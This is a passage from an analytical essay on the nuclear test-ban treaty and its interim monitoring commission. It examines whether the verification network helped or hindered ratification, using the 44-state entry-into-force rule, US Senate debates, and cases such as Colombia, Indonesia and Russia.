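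That higher standard corresponds to I. But Levy's voters know from the start what the worldwide deal is worth and learn nothing from the smaller deal. A government that has watched the monitoring network for years may become more confident in verification, so his finding that the smaller step never helps does not carry over to the test ban. Levy's decisive voter also prefers the two-country deal to the worldwide one, whereas the test-ban treaty would keep the monitoring and add to it. A state that wants the ban may therefore prefer the treaty to the interim body and still not ratify, because the improvement is too small to outweigh the political difficulty of ratifying.

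In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled a different situation, in which companies cut pollution voluntarily to head off a law. Consumers would like stricter rules but must pay to organise before they can lobby for them. The companies act first and cut just enough that the further gain from a law no longer justifies that cost. American data on toxic releases fit this account, since companies made larger cuts where conservation groups had more members and regulation was a greater threat. Both companies and consumers can end up better off because they avoid the expense of a political fight.

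Supporters of the test ban resemble the consumers in this model, since another ratification campaign would take years and might fail. A hold-out state that stops testing and helps pay for the monitoring resembles the companies. The Commission fits the model less well, because the signatories created it to prepare for the treaty rather than prevent it. The model also treats the companies' cuts as lasting, whereas a government can end a moratorium at any time. Supporters who settle for a moratorium may therefore avoid another campaign but later see testing resume.

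### The complaint that interim steps bind states without their consent

Some politicians have made almost the opposite complaint, that governments use interim steps to impose a treaty the responsible legislature has not approved. In 2016, while the Obama administration was seeking what became Security Council Resolution 2310, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the plan. Its Republican chairman, Bob Corker, said he had no objection to the American policy of not testing, but he feared the resolution would help turn that policy into customary international law, which arises when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. A future president who wanted to test might then be bound by a rule the Senate had never accepted.

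The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript, *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban* (2017), shows that Benjamin Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, shared Corker's concern for the Senate's powers. Cardin answered that concern by reading from a letter in which Secretary of State John Kerry promised not to support a resolution that imposed a legally binding ban.

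Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, gave the fullest version of the complaint in *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test* (2016). He warned that the Security Council often takes "baby steps" before it imposes an obligation. His main concern was the duty of signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. If a nuclear test would breach that duty, he argued, a president could commit the country not to test by signing the treaty, without the Senate's approval.

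The duty lasts until a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join the treaty. Rademaker expected most senators to think their 1999 vote had made that clear. The Clinton administration disagreed and told other governments that the United States would continue to honour its obligations as a signatory. In 2008 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's secretary of state, wrote that the signature created no legal obligations. Rademaker thought the Obama administration was treating the duty as back in effect, and objected that a legal obligation should not switch on and off with each new president.

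Krepon (2016), however, testified in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that nothing in the planned resolution would infringe on the Senate's powers. Sanders-Zakre (2016), in *Key Takeaways from the Senate Hearing on the CTBT UNSCR Initiative*, agreed, but concluded that the United States, as a signatory, had a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Rademaker disputed that duty. According to the American Institute of Physics, the administration defended its position as consistent with the Senate's constitutional role, but Corker and other Republicans remained sceptical.

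The Security Council adopted a non-binding resolution, which Republican senator Tom Cotton called "toothless", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Republicans Criticize, Democrats Laud U.N. Security Council Resolution on CTBT* (2016). But the resolution did take note of the five nuclear powers' statement on testing, which Rademaker had anticipated and opposed. The resolution did little to constrain the next administration. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review kept open the option of resuming nuclear tests if necessary, and Carlson doubted that the argument based on a signatory's duty would hold for the United States.

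The complaint can also apply to the Commission's own work. Carlson argues that states accept obligations by taking part in the Commission, paying for it and hosting its stations, and that these obligations limit their freedom to renounce the treaty. He also suggests that the network's operation helps counter any claim that the long delay has released ratifying states from their duties. On this view, the interim body makes it harder for states to leave the treaty, even if it doesn't help with ratification.

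Some members of the Commission have questioned whether provisional operation should include routinely sharing station data, and some states oppose provisional application of the treaty. Carlson thinks the preparations should include data sharing, because analysts need practice with real events before the treaty enters into force. Excluding data sharing would give states fewer duties before they ratify but leave the network less prepared.

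### Why the same body attracts both complaints

The Commission gives states both benefits and duties when they sign. People who want states to ratify see governments collecting the benefits before they have committed themselves. Senators who want to protect their power over treaties see a commitment they never approved.

The two complaints have opposite effects on the ratification condition. If interim steps prevent a state from testing, it has less left to give up by ratifying, so c falls. But if the same steps restrain its rivals, the state already has part of what the treaty would give it, so I rises. An interim arrangement that binds states more firmly could therefore make ratification either more or less likely.

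Cardin supported the moratorium and thought the treaty was unlikely to enter into force soon. He told his colleagues at the hearing that the administration was using the United Nations to strengthen the moratorium, "not to advance the treaty". He meant to reassure senators who feared an obligation they had not approved, but critics of interim arrangements could take the remark as a sign that he had settled for the moratorium in place of the treaty.

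## The case that the body hardly affects ratification

Some doubt that the Commission's work influences whether governments ratify, though its supporters and critics both think it does. The doubters think a government decides according to its security interests and domestic politics, and that under the treaty's rules any one of 44 states can then prevent its entry into force. If they are right, the monitoring network has neither hastened nor delayed the treaty's entry into force.

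The list of ratifiers gives this view some support. Of the 44 Annex 2 states, Carlson counts 35 that have renounced nuclear weapons, and with them nuclear tests, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of these except Egypt and Iran have ratified the test ban. The other nine have nuclear weapons, and of these only Britain and France remain ratifiers. Germany and China have the same right to the Commission's data, but Germany had already given up the freedom to test before it ratified. The pattern isn't conclusive, because nuclear-armed states may also have the most to fear from a rival's secret test and so care most about verification.

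Some states refused to sign before the network existed. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (May 1997) reported, two months after the secretariat opened, that India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only Annex 2 states that had not signed. The Commission cannot have caused those refusals, and the three states still have not signed after almost thirty years of its work.

The number of missing ratifications is also the same as in June 2009, when CTBTO put it at nine. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia has revoked its ratification. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia did so to "mirror" the American position, which suggests that it was reacting to another government rather than to anything the Commission did.

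### How the 44-state rule came about

The negotiators paid little attention to entry into force until the last months of the talks. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks they wrongly expected to settle this part of the text easily at the end, as had usually happened with earlier treaties. She reported on the talks from Geneva and later interviewed several of the ambassadors, though she had also campaigned for a test ban.

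Australia and Japan wanted the treaty to start after a set number of ratifications, so that no single state could block it. Russia, Britain, China and at first France wanted to bind every state able to test. These were the five recognised nuclear powers and three "threshold" states, India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Grigory Berdennikov, the Russian ambassador, argued that a treaty in force without the key states might become "a caricature of itself".

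Naming the three outright might have seemed to recognise them as nuclear powers, so governments proposed longer lists that included them. Britain suggested listing every member of the Conference on Disarmament, while Russia preferred all states with nuclear reactors or nuclear research programmes.

The United States wanted all five nuclear powers to ratify but worried that a long list of required states would make the treaty harder to achieve. It suggested a conference at which the states that had ratified could waive the remaining requirements. They could meet if all five had ratified but the treaty was still not in force two years after opening for signature. Many delegations liked the idea but objected to the condition that all five ratify first, which Mexico called "multi-hostage taking". Britain opposed a waiver, and Russia and China also insisted on a strict rule.

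In March 1996 Britain informally suggested a formula that would cover only the five and the three, and Pakistan put it into the draft text. *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom* (Johnson 1996), written during the talks, explained that Pakistan was certain to stay out if India did, so it wanted the treaty to depend on India too.

The next attempt tied the rule to the monitoring network. On 28 May Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, issued a draft that required all 37 states due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory to ratify. The reasoning was that hosting a facility already showed some commitment to the treaty. Scientists who had helped design the network warned against making the network depend on the outcome of this dispute. India denounced the pressure as coercive, and on 26 June it withdrew all its stations from the plan.

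Johnson blames the formula for driving India out of technical cooperation that might have built its confidence over time. The timing makes this less certain, since Ramaker had introduced a different formula six days earlier and India objected to any rule that put pressure on it. Still, the quarrel over ratification damaged the monitoring, and that damage is easier to document than any effect of monitoring on ratification.

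The final text requires ratification by 44 states with power or research reactors and contains no waiver. It provides only for conferences of the states that have ratified, starting three years after the treaty opened for signature.

Krepon blames the rule on China, Russia and France. He says their leaders felt obliged to sign but were reluctant to stop testing for good. Johnson, whose account is more detailed, gives Britain a much larger role and says that France had moved towards the American position by 1996. She also doubts that Russia would have abandoned the treaty over a looser rule. A former American official told her of a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks failed. If his memory is right, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India.

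American demands on verification may have made the entry-into-force rule worse. Johnson wrote in 1996 that Washington seemed willing to give up workable conditions for entry into force in exchange for Chinese and Russian concessions on inspections. Parts of the American intelligence and defence agencies were reportedly threatening to block ratification if their delegation gave way on inspections.

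The table applies the main proposals to the ratifications in place today.

| Proposed rule | Put forward by | Would today's ratifications satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | No: China, Russia and the United States are missing |
| The five nuclear powers, then a conference able to waive the rest | United States | No: the same three are missing |
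| The five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, informally | No: six are missing |
| 44 states with reactors and no waiver | Final text | No: nine are missing |

The treaty would have been in force for many years under the Japanese or Australian rule, even with the same monitoring network. The American waiver would not have brought it into force, because the United States has not ratified. This comparison assumes that governments would have ratified at the same pace under every rule. Some might have hesitated if ratifying had bound them at once, and some hold-outs might have joined rather than be left outside a working treaty.

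### Research on entry-into-force rules

In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, a student paper at Temple University, Diallo (2014) argues that states set harder conditions for a treaty's entry into force when they fear free riders, which benefit from others' restraint without accepting any themselves. She coded 74 treaties, scoring each 0 if it needed only a set number of ratifications and 1 if it also required ratification by particular states or groups of states.

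Only one of the 21 human rights treaties scored 1, while all six trade agreements did. Nearly all the security treaties that scored 1 dealt with nuclear weapons or nuclear testing. A government loses little if another state breaks a human rights treaty, but it may lose a great deal if a rival keeps testing nuclear weapons. Her study of the test-ban talks fits this explanation, since the United States feared a disadvantage if it joined and other nuclear powers did not.

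Her results are only suggestive. She had expected human rights treaties to have demanding rules and explained the opposite result afterwards. The sample was small, and she acknowledges that three codings were judgement calls. The two-point scale also gives very different rules the same score. The partial test ban of 1963 needed ratification by only three named states and took effect within months, but it would score 1, the same as a treaty that needs 44. She also does not measure whether demanding rules delay entry into force.

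A strict rule does help a cautious government, which can ratify knowing that it will not be bound before its rivals. British officials apparently hoped that this would persuade Pakistan to join, which would isolate India. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in June 1996 that making the treaty depend on India would turn it into an explosive issue in Indian politics. Pakistan voted for the text that September but would not sign before India did.

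### When each hold-out waits for the others

The 44-state rule affects the ratification condition, p(qV − I) + r > c, through p, the chance that a state's own ratification brings the treaty into force. That happens only if every other hold-out ratifies too. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), which models decisions that need unanimity, shows how quickly such a chance shrinks as the number of parties grows. If each of the other eight hold-outs has a 75% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all eight ratify is 0.75⁸, or about 10%.

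The state from the earlier examples (V = 10, c = 4, r = 0) does not ratify even with complete confidence in verification (q = 1) and no interim benefits (I = 0), because the left side is 0.1 × 10 = 1, well below 4. If its confidence is 0.9 and the Commission's services are worth 6 to it, as in the critics' example, the left side falls to 0.3 and the state still refuses. A low p shrinks both the gain in confidence that supporters emphasise and the interim benefits that worry critics by the same proportion.

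Even with perfect verification, this state would ratify only if p exceeded 0.4. Each of the other eight would need about an 89% chance of ratifying for p to be that high.

But the hold-outs' decisions are probably not independent. Diallo writes that all the missing Annex 2 states had promised to follow the United States. If that were true, p would be close to 1 for the United States, and anything that persuaded it to ratify could matter enormously. However, she takes the claim from a secondary source, and it does not fit Egypt's demand that every state join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She also leaves North Korea off her list of missing states.

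The example may also exaggerate what a state loses by ratifying. The political burden of winning approval at home falls on the state immediately, but the treaty's ban binds it only if the treaty enters into force. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of loss come from giving up the option to test. If p, the probability of entry into force, is 0.1, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and a small diplomatic reward would be enough to persuade the state to ratify.

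Small states outside Annex 2, for which p is zero, face a much easier choice. If such a state values the diplomatic credit from ratifying at 1 and the political effort at 0.5, it ratifies. This could explain why total ratifications have risen from the 168 that Carlson counted in March 2019 to 179, although no Annex 2 state has ratified in that time and entry into force is no closer.

The Commission may still help with some of these ratifications by making them easier or more rewarding. For instance, its staff invited experts from Comoros to a training workshop in Namibia, and Comoros ratified in February 2021. The argument that the body hardly affects ratification is therefore stronger for the hold-outs than for states in general.

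Some models of AI agreements also separate the question of whether monitoring deters cheating from the question of whether countries will join. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), monitoring has to deter countries from secretly breaking an agreement, but each country joins only if cooperating leaves it better off than racing, even after paying for the monitoring. Better detection may therefore cost so much that countries won't join voluntarily. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a country far enough ahead in a race may prefer to stay out, although its rival could offer concessions to bring it in.

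### Judging the body by what it delivers now

Some supporters of the Commission conclude that people should stop judging it by ratifications, because entry into force depends mainly on the security environment. They would judge it by what it controls, which is how many stations it completes, how well it processes their data and how many countries it trains to use that data. By those measures it has made steady progress, and it already does most of the nuclear test monitoring the treaty requires of it.

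Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *From Particles to Policy*, a paper on stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Among their precedents for monitoring such a programme, the test ban is the case where states solved the measurement problem but not the political problem. They still want governments to develop the measuring tools early, because agreement would be harder without them. Three of the four authors work at Stardust Labs, which has an interest in the engineered particles they discuss.

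They go too far in calling measurement solved, since the treaty bans explosions of every size and inspections can't begin until it enters into force. Their account of the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, also suggests that good data are rarely enough to attract members. That agreement restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave governments a separate reason to join.

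Supporters who still expect the network to help ratification can reply that thirty years may be too short a test. Governments change, and the network's record will be available when one that wants the treaty comes to power. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, disagreement over a negotiating mandate held up the Conference on Disarmament for years after 1982. Seismologists kept working, and their methods were available when talks began in 1994. In 2009 Tibor Tóth, then head of the Commission, was confident that entry into force would follow quickly once the right leadership was in place. But he gave no date, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong. France and China took more than twenty years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty was already in force and could put pressure on them.

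Critics answer that if the Commission had taken the treaty's place, people would be likely to say that the monitoring already does its job and that ratification is a separate matter. Judging the body only by its stations and data would also hide any harm it did to the treaty, because a network that made governments complacent would score just as well. And p is low partly because governments have not changed the 44-state rule, which they could in principle do by waiver or amendment. They might have tried harder if they had needed the treaty in force to get the data.

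## Whether the monitoring network changed any state's decision on the test ban

Most of the Annex 2 states, whose ratification the treaty needs to enter into force, ratified it when little of the monitoring network existed. In April 2000 only 25 stations were sending data to Vienna, and only as a trial, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2018). The first performance test of the whole system was under way in June 2004, with 130 stations and four laboratories. By then 32 of the 44 Annex 2 states had ratified. Any evidence that the network's record changed a state's decision should therefore come mainly from the other twelve.

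### Ratifications as the network grew

The table shows the growth of the network alongside the number of ratifications. It includes a station or laboratory only after the Commission has certified that it meets the technical requirements.

| Date | Certified facilities (of 337) | All ratifications | Annex 2 ratifications (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2004 | 87 | 114 | 32 |
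| June 2006 | 167 | 132 | 34 |
| January 2008 | over 220 | 144 | 35 |
| November 2009 | 250 | 151 | 35 |
| March 2012 | at least 270 | 157 | 36 |
| July 2026 | 307 | 179 | 35 |

Most of the figures up to 2012 come from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' chronology. Those for January 2008 come from CTBTO's *Colombia ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), and those for 2026 from the announcement of Tonga's ratification. The total for June 2004 is a count backwards from Vietnam, which became the 132nd state to ratify in March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). The Annex 2 figure falls at the end because Russia revoked its ratification. (Chernenko still includes Russia and so counts 36.)

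Annex 2 ratifications slowed as the monitoring network filled out, though they should have sped up if watching the stations work persuades doubtful governments. Thirty-two Annex 2 states ratified in the first eight years, four in the next eight and none in the fourteen since. When Colombia ratified in January 2008, Tibor Tóth, then head of the Commission, called it "a tipping point" and said he expected other Annex 2 countries to follow, but only Indonesia has.

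Critics of the Commission would expect this slowdown, since governments that already have the data have less need of the treaty. But willing governments ratify first, so the pace would have dropped anyway as only reluctant ones remained. Even as a share of the states left, ratifications fell steeply, from about 73% of the Annex 2 states in the first period to a third of the remaining twelve in the second, which was equally long. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether the last twelve were more reluctant from the start or something made them so.

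Free data doesn't make governments in general lose interest in ratifying. States outside Annex 2 provide a partial check on this, because they receive the same data as the Annex 2 states. Of the 147 that have now signed, 82 had ratified by June 2004, 121 by March 2012 and all but three by July 2026.

This check does not rule out the more careful version of the critics' argument. States outside Annex 2 cannot bring the treaty into force by ratifying, so the interim benefits do not affect their decision to ratify. They can ratify for the diplomatic credit and keep receiving the data on the same terms. Even if the network were a strong substitute for the treaty among the hold-outs, that effect would not show up among these states.

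The figures best fit the view that the network hardly matters, but almost any list that grew quickly and then stalled would fit it too. The reasons individual governments gave are therefore a better test.

### Vietnam and Indonesia

Four Annex 2 states ratified after June 2004: the Democratic Republic of the Congo later that year, Vietnam in 2006, Colombia in 2008 and Indonesia in 2012.

Vietnam had backed the treaty for years without much enthusiasm for its terms. Nguyen (2001), in *Statement at the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force*, told other governments that Vietnam fully supported the treaty's aims "even if it leaves much to be desired". Tran (2003), in *Statement at the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force*, credited it with a critical role in preventing the development of nuclear weapons. Vietnam deposited its ratification on 10 March 2006, according to CTBTO's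 *Viet Nam becomes the thirty-fourth Annex 2 State to ratify* (2006). Ten days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Le Dzung said the decision showed Vietnam's consistent policy of supporting disarmament, according to VOV's *Vietnam committed to nuclear disarmament* (2006).

Vietnam could have given that reason in 1996. It has nothing to do with how well the stations worked, and it doesn't explain why ratification took almost ten years. The delay may have been due only to a crowded legislative calendar.

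Indonesia is a more useful case because it received a valuable service from the Commission before it ratified. If such services made governments lose interest in the treaty, Indonesia would probably have done so. It signed an agreement in November 2008 to use the network's data for tsunami warnings, and still went on to ratify. In April 2010 its foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, announced that Indonesia would soon ratify without waiting for the United States and China. The treaty went to parliament the following week, parliament approved it in December 2011, and Indonesia deposited its ratification two months later.

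Natalegawa's announcement suggests that Indonesia had been waiting for the United States and China to ratify, then decided not to wait any longer. In 2009 American and Chinese delegates had both said that their governments would pursue ratification, which may have made ratifying first look less risky. The tsunami agreement didn't prevent Indonesia from ratifying. It may have built some goodwill towards the Commission, but Natalegawa's explanation was about other governments.

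### Colombia and the unpaid dues

Colombia took longer to ratify. Its congress had approved the treaty by November 2001, but the government did not deposit its ratification until 29 January 2008. At three successive conferences on entry into force, Colombian officials said that the difficulty was money the country owed to the Commission, a reason that none of the three views would have predicted.

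Charry Samper (2001), in *Intervention of Ambassador Hector Charry Samper*, spoke of constitutional obstacles to paying contributions that fell due before ratification. Misión Permanente de Colombia's *Declaración de la Delegación de Colombia* (2003) explains that the Colombian government could budget for a contribution to an international organisation only if it had a legal obligation to pay. That obligation normally came from the law approving the treaty that created the organisation. But the duty to pay for the Commission came from a resolution of the signatories, not from the treaty, and Colombia had not yet ratified the treaty.

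The Colombian delegation called this situation unique. It argued that the law of treaties requires a signatory only to refrain from defeating a treaty's object and purpose, whereas the resolution made states fund an organisation merely because they had signed. Japan had suggested several ways around the problem, but Colombia said its constitution ruled them out. It asked the Commission to write off the debt, and promised that it could then deposit its ratification and start paying. It added that the write-off would set no precedent, since no other Annex 2 state had raised the same difficulty.

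By Colombia's own account, its constitution barred the payments, but it did not bar ratification. Colombia chose to delay ratification until the payment problem was settled. Presumably it did not want to join a treaty while owing money it could not lawfully pay. The argument also suited a government that wanted its debt cancelled. When the Commission announced the ratification in 2008, it did not explain how the two sides had settled the matter.

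Colombia also had a political complaint. Girón Duarte (2005), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Jaime Girón Duarte*, said that Colombia could not justify ever higher payments for a system to watch the nuclear powers while there was no sign of the treaty entering into force. He wanted Colombia's ratification to take effect as part of a treaty in force, and proposed that experts find a way to remove the 44-state requirement.

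The Commission therefore seems to have delayed an Annex 2 ratification by charging Colombia for the interim work, which raises c, the cost of ratifying, in the ratification condition. This is nearly the opposite of substitution, since Colombia found the interim arrangement expensive and wanted it to end.

Verification was one of Colombia's reasons for supporting the treaty. In its 2003 statement, Colombia said it had no technology of its own to watch for nuclear tests, and so placed its confidence in the treaty's effectiveness, transparency and reliability. It also mentioned the monitoring station it hosts. Supporters of the Commission expect this reasoning from a country with few instruments. However, Charry Samper had said much the same in 2001, when the network was far from complete, so the stations' later performance cannot have produced that confidence.

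### The United States

The United States is the hardest case for supporters, because American opponents made verification a central objection and the network has since greatly weakened that objection. In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 67 votes in favour. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010), opponents' two main objections were that nobody could verify the ban and that the United States could not maintain its nuclear deterrent without testing.

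A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences examined the first objection soon afterwards and concluded in 2002 that, once the network was fully working, no state could be confident of hiding an underground test larger than one or two kilotons. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Academy's March 2012 update found that verification science had advanced over the decade. It noted the impressive growth of the network, by then more than 80% complete, and its detection of North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009.

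These findings narrowed the verification objection but did not remove it, since a senator could accept both studies and still worry about tests too small to detect. How much those tests matter depends on whether they would give a rival a useful military advantage, which better seismometers cannot show. The 2012 study also did not address the political question of whether the Senate should approve the treaty.

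Rose Gottemoeller, the Obama administration's assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the Commission in June 2011 that strong progress on the monitoring stations would make it easier to convince senators to approve the test ban. She declined to say when the administration would ask them. President Obama had promised in Prague in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but in May 2010 his administration decided to wait until the Senate had approved New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia. The Senate approved New START that December, but the test ban did not come up for a second vote. By 2016 the administration had turned to the Security Council instead.

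The US Senate has not voted on the treaty again since 1999, when it fell 19 votes short. The improvement in monitoring since then has not been enough to secure ratification, but it may still have persuaded some senators. If the network's performance had won over ten of them, the treaty would still have failed, and no president would have had a reason to try again.

Still, the second objection would have remained even with perfect monitoring. A senator who believes that the United States may one day need to test its own weapons has a reason to vote against the treaty, however well it can detect other countries' tests. For such a senator, the political drawbacks may outweigh any added confidence in the monitoring.

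Critics of the Commission can point out that the United States funded the monitoring network instead of ratifying the treaty. Congress appropriated $14.2 million for the network for 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, although President George W. Bush did not intend to seek approval for the treaty. In 2011 the United States gave another $25.5 million to rebuild an underwater listening station in the southern Indian Ocean. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review also supported the network but ruled out ratification.

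A government could behave this way because the network had replaced the treaty, or because it opposed the treaty for other reasons and found the data useful. The timing of the Senate's 1999 vote favours the second explanation. The posture review did not say that the network made ratification unnecessary.

The American position has changed little since. Chernenko writes that President Biden's administration revised it on paper but with no practical result, and President Trump has since spoken of resuming tests. She also reports that the Trump administration does not seem to trust the network much and is improving the older American system for detecting foreign explosions. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, reportedly wants the United States to be able to tell on its own whether its adversaries are testing. Chernenko takes the remark from TASS, a Russian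 state news agency, so the wording deserves some caution. If Chernenko is right, Washington considers its own monitoring good enough, but not the network's, and it would have its own system even without the Commission.

### What the other hold-outs ask for

The conditions below come mainly from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's 2010 survey, and the rest from Egypt's and Israel's statements at the 2025 conference. The survey is second-hand, and the Center wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so it may exaggerate how many countries would ratify if the United States did.

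| Hold-out | Condition stated or reported | Would better monitoring meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Will probably ratify after the United States does | No |
| India | Might move after American, or perhaps Chinese, ratification | No |
| Pakistan | Will sign once India does | No |
| Egypt | Peace in the Middle East; every state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty; disarmament by the nuclear powers | No |
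| Israel | Peace in the region, and strong verification there | In part |
| Iran | Objects that the treaty falls short of its original disarmament aims | No |
| North Korea | No clear condition; a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea might help | No |

Israel is the only state whose condition concerns monitoring, and it wants more monitoring, not less. It has taken a close interest in the technical work. In April 2015 about 100 experts from 30 countries met at Ramat-Gan, near Tel Aviv, to review the lessons of the Commission's practice inspection in Jordan. Ten years later Israel complained about gaps in the interim network's coverage, which suggests that it was not content with the network.

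China's technical cooperation has grown without any change in its position on ratification. In 2001, China told the sixteenth session of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission that it had always paid its contribution in full and would continue to, despite strong reservations about how the Commission divided the costs. Chinese stations began sending data to Vienna only in January 2014, after Lassina Zerbo, Tóth's successor, had pressed for it. China announced its first five certified stations at the end of 2017.

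The order of events does not show whether these steps led towards ratification, as supporters might have expected, or took its place, as critics might suspect. In January 2011, three years before its stations began sending data, China joined the United States in a statement supporting the treaty's early entry into force. It had not ratified by then, so it was already holding back when its technical contribution was much smaller.

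Pakistan attends the Commission as an observer, and in May 2018 it received the Commission's officials for a first meeting in the country. It expressed support for the treaty but remains one of the three hold-outs that have not signed.

Several of these conditions depend on another hold-out acting first. A government gives up little by setting such a condition while nobody expects the other government to move, and Indonesia showed that a government can drop one when it wants to.

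### Russia's change of course

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Chernenko writes that Russian officials blame Washington for keeping the treaty out of force. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025) reported that New Zealand was still voicing concern about Russia's decision at a United Nations meeting in September 2025.

Monitoring was not part of that explanation, but Russia lost none of the Commission's services as a result of the decision. It later completed its monitoring facilities and now hosts the second-largest part of the network, after the United States.

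Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, has since cited the completion of those facilities as proof that Russia remains committed to the test ban. None of these governments has come closer to offering the network as a substitute for ratification. But Ryabkov was defending a decision already taken, and he did not say that the network had made the decision easier.

A rule limiting the network's data to states that had ratified the treaty could have given Russia another reason not to revoke its ratification. But Russia has its own monitoring service and wanted to match the United States, which would have faced the same rule. Moscow might have revoked its ratification anyway and also stopped work on its stations, which would have weakened the network without helping the treaty.

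### The lack of direct evidence for substitution

No hold-out in these cases named the working network as a reason not to ratify. The closest argument is still that of Arundhati Ghose, India's former ambassador, who wrote that voluntary moratoria amount to a test ban in practice, but she was not writing about the Commission. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence that the network has replaced the treaty for any state.

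A government's silence about the monitoring data is weak evidence that the network didn't affect its decision. A government that stayed out because it already had the data would have good reasons not to say so. It would be admitting that it took the benefits of a treaty whose obligations it refused, and other members might respond by proposing to restrict the data to states that had ratified. It would be safer to cite regional peace or the behaviour of the United States.

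The hold-outs' silence is only weak evidence against substitution, as we can see with some invented numbers. Six of the hold-outs have signed the treaty and so receive the data. Suppose the network had satisfied all six, and each independently had a 5% chance of saying so in public. The chance that none would say so is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If there had been no substitution, the chance would be 100%. Someone who first thought substitution was as likely as not should therefore lower its probability only from 50% to about 42%.

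The network could also replace the treaty without any government deciding that it should. A foreign minister who already receives the network's data may leave the treaty off the cabinet's agenda for another year, and a senator's staff may never get around to requesting a hearing. Nobody would have to give a reason, and the people involved might not know that the network had influenced them.

Governments that ratified had no such reason to stay silent. If one had ratified because the stations had been shown to work, saying so would have pleased the Commission and put pressure on its neighbours. Vietnam and Indonesia gave other reasons, and Colombia was confident in verification before most of the stations existed. The lack of such a statement is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the network wins ratifications than the hold-outs' silence is against the claim that it substitutes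 for the treaty.

Three late ratifiers are too few to rule out a small effect, and governments often cite principles in public for decisions they made on practical grounds. Private records, such as a ministry's internal advice, would be more revealing. Advice against pushing for ratification because the country already received the data would be good evidence for the critics, while advice that years of reliable detections had answered the defence ministry's doubts would be equally good evidence for the supporters.

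## How well the test-ban arrangement works without the treaty in force

If the Commission has weakened demand for the treaty, the damage depends on how well the interim arrangement substitutes for it. Governments have lost little if the arrangement works nearly as well, but if it is likely to fail in a crisis, they have given up a binding ban for one that lasts only as long as the nuclear powers want it to.

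### Thirty years with very few tests

Nuclear testing has almost stopped. Robert Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that governments set off a nuclear explosion about every nine days in the fifty years after 1945 (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). They have announced fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. The last test was in September 2017, and in January 2026 the time without one became the longest since 1945, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945*.

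India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out all the known nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them has signed it. This may mean that signing restrains governments, or only that governments planning to test chose not to sign.

Floyd credits verification with establishing the norm against testing, but the dates only partly support this. Carlson notes that Russia last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, so three of the five recognised nuclear powers had stopped before negotiators began work on the treaty. France and China stopped in 1996, before the Commission had any stations. The previous longest gap between tests, from Pakistan's in 1998 to North Korea's first in 2006, also lasted more than eight years, and the network was still far from complete when that gap ended.

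The nuclear powers have technical reasons for restraint too. Rusten (2026) writes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that American energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country does not need explosive tests. Computer simulations and non-explosive experiments are enough to maintain its weapons, and Russia relies on similar methods. Both countries have data from hundreds of past tests, so they would lose most if less experienced states began testing again. Rusten thinks China would gain more from new tests but is very unlikely to be the first to resume them.

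Still, if each government refrains from testing only as long as its rivals do, each needs a way to know whether the others are testing. The monitoring network provides part of that information, and governments with good instruments of their own use them to get the rest.

### What the network cannot settle

The treaty provides for four means of verification, but only the monitoring network is running. The other three must wait until the treaty enters into force. They are formal requests for an explanation, on-site inspections, and a scheme under which members give notice of large chemical explosions so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests.

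These other means matter most for small explosions. The network's designers aimed to detect tests of about one kiloton, and better technology has since lowered the threshold to about half a kiloton, or 500 tonnes. Its stations record much smaller events, but analysts can't always tell what caused them. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Floyd said his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, and linked the admission to fears of a secret Iranian test.

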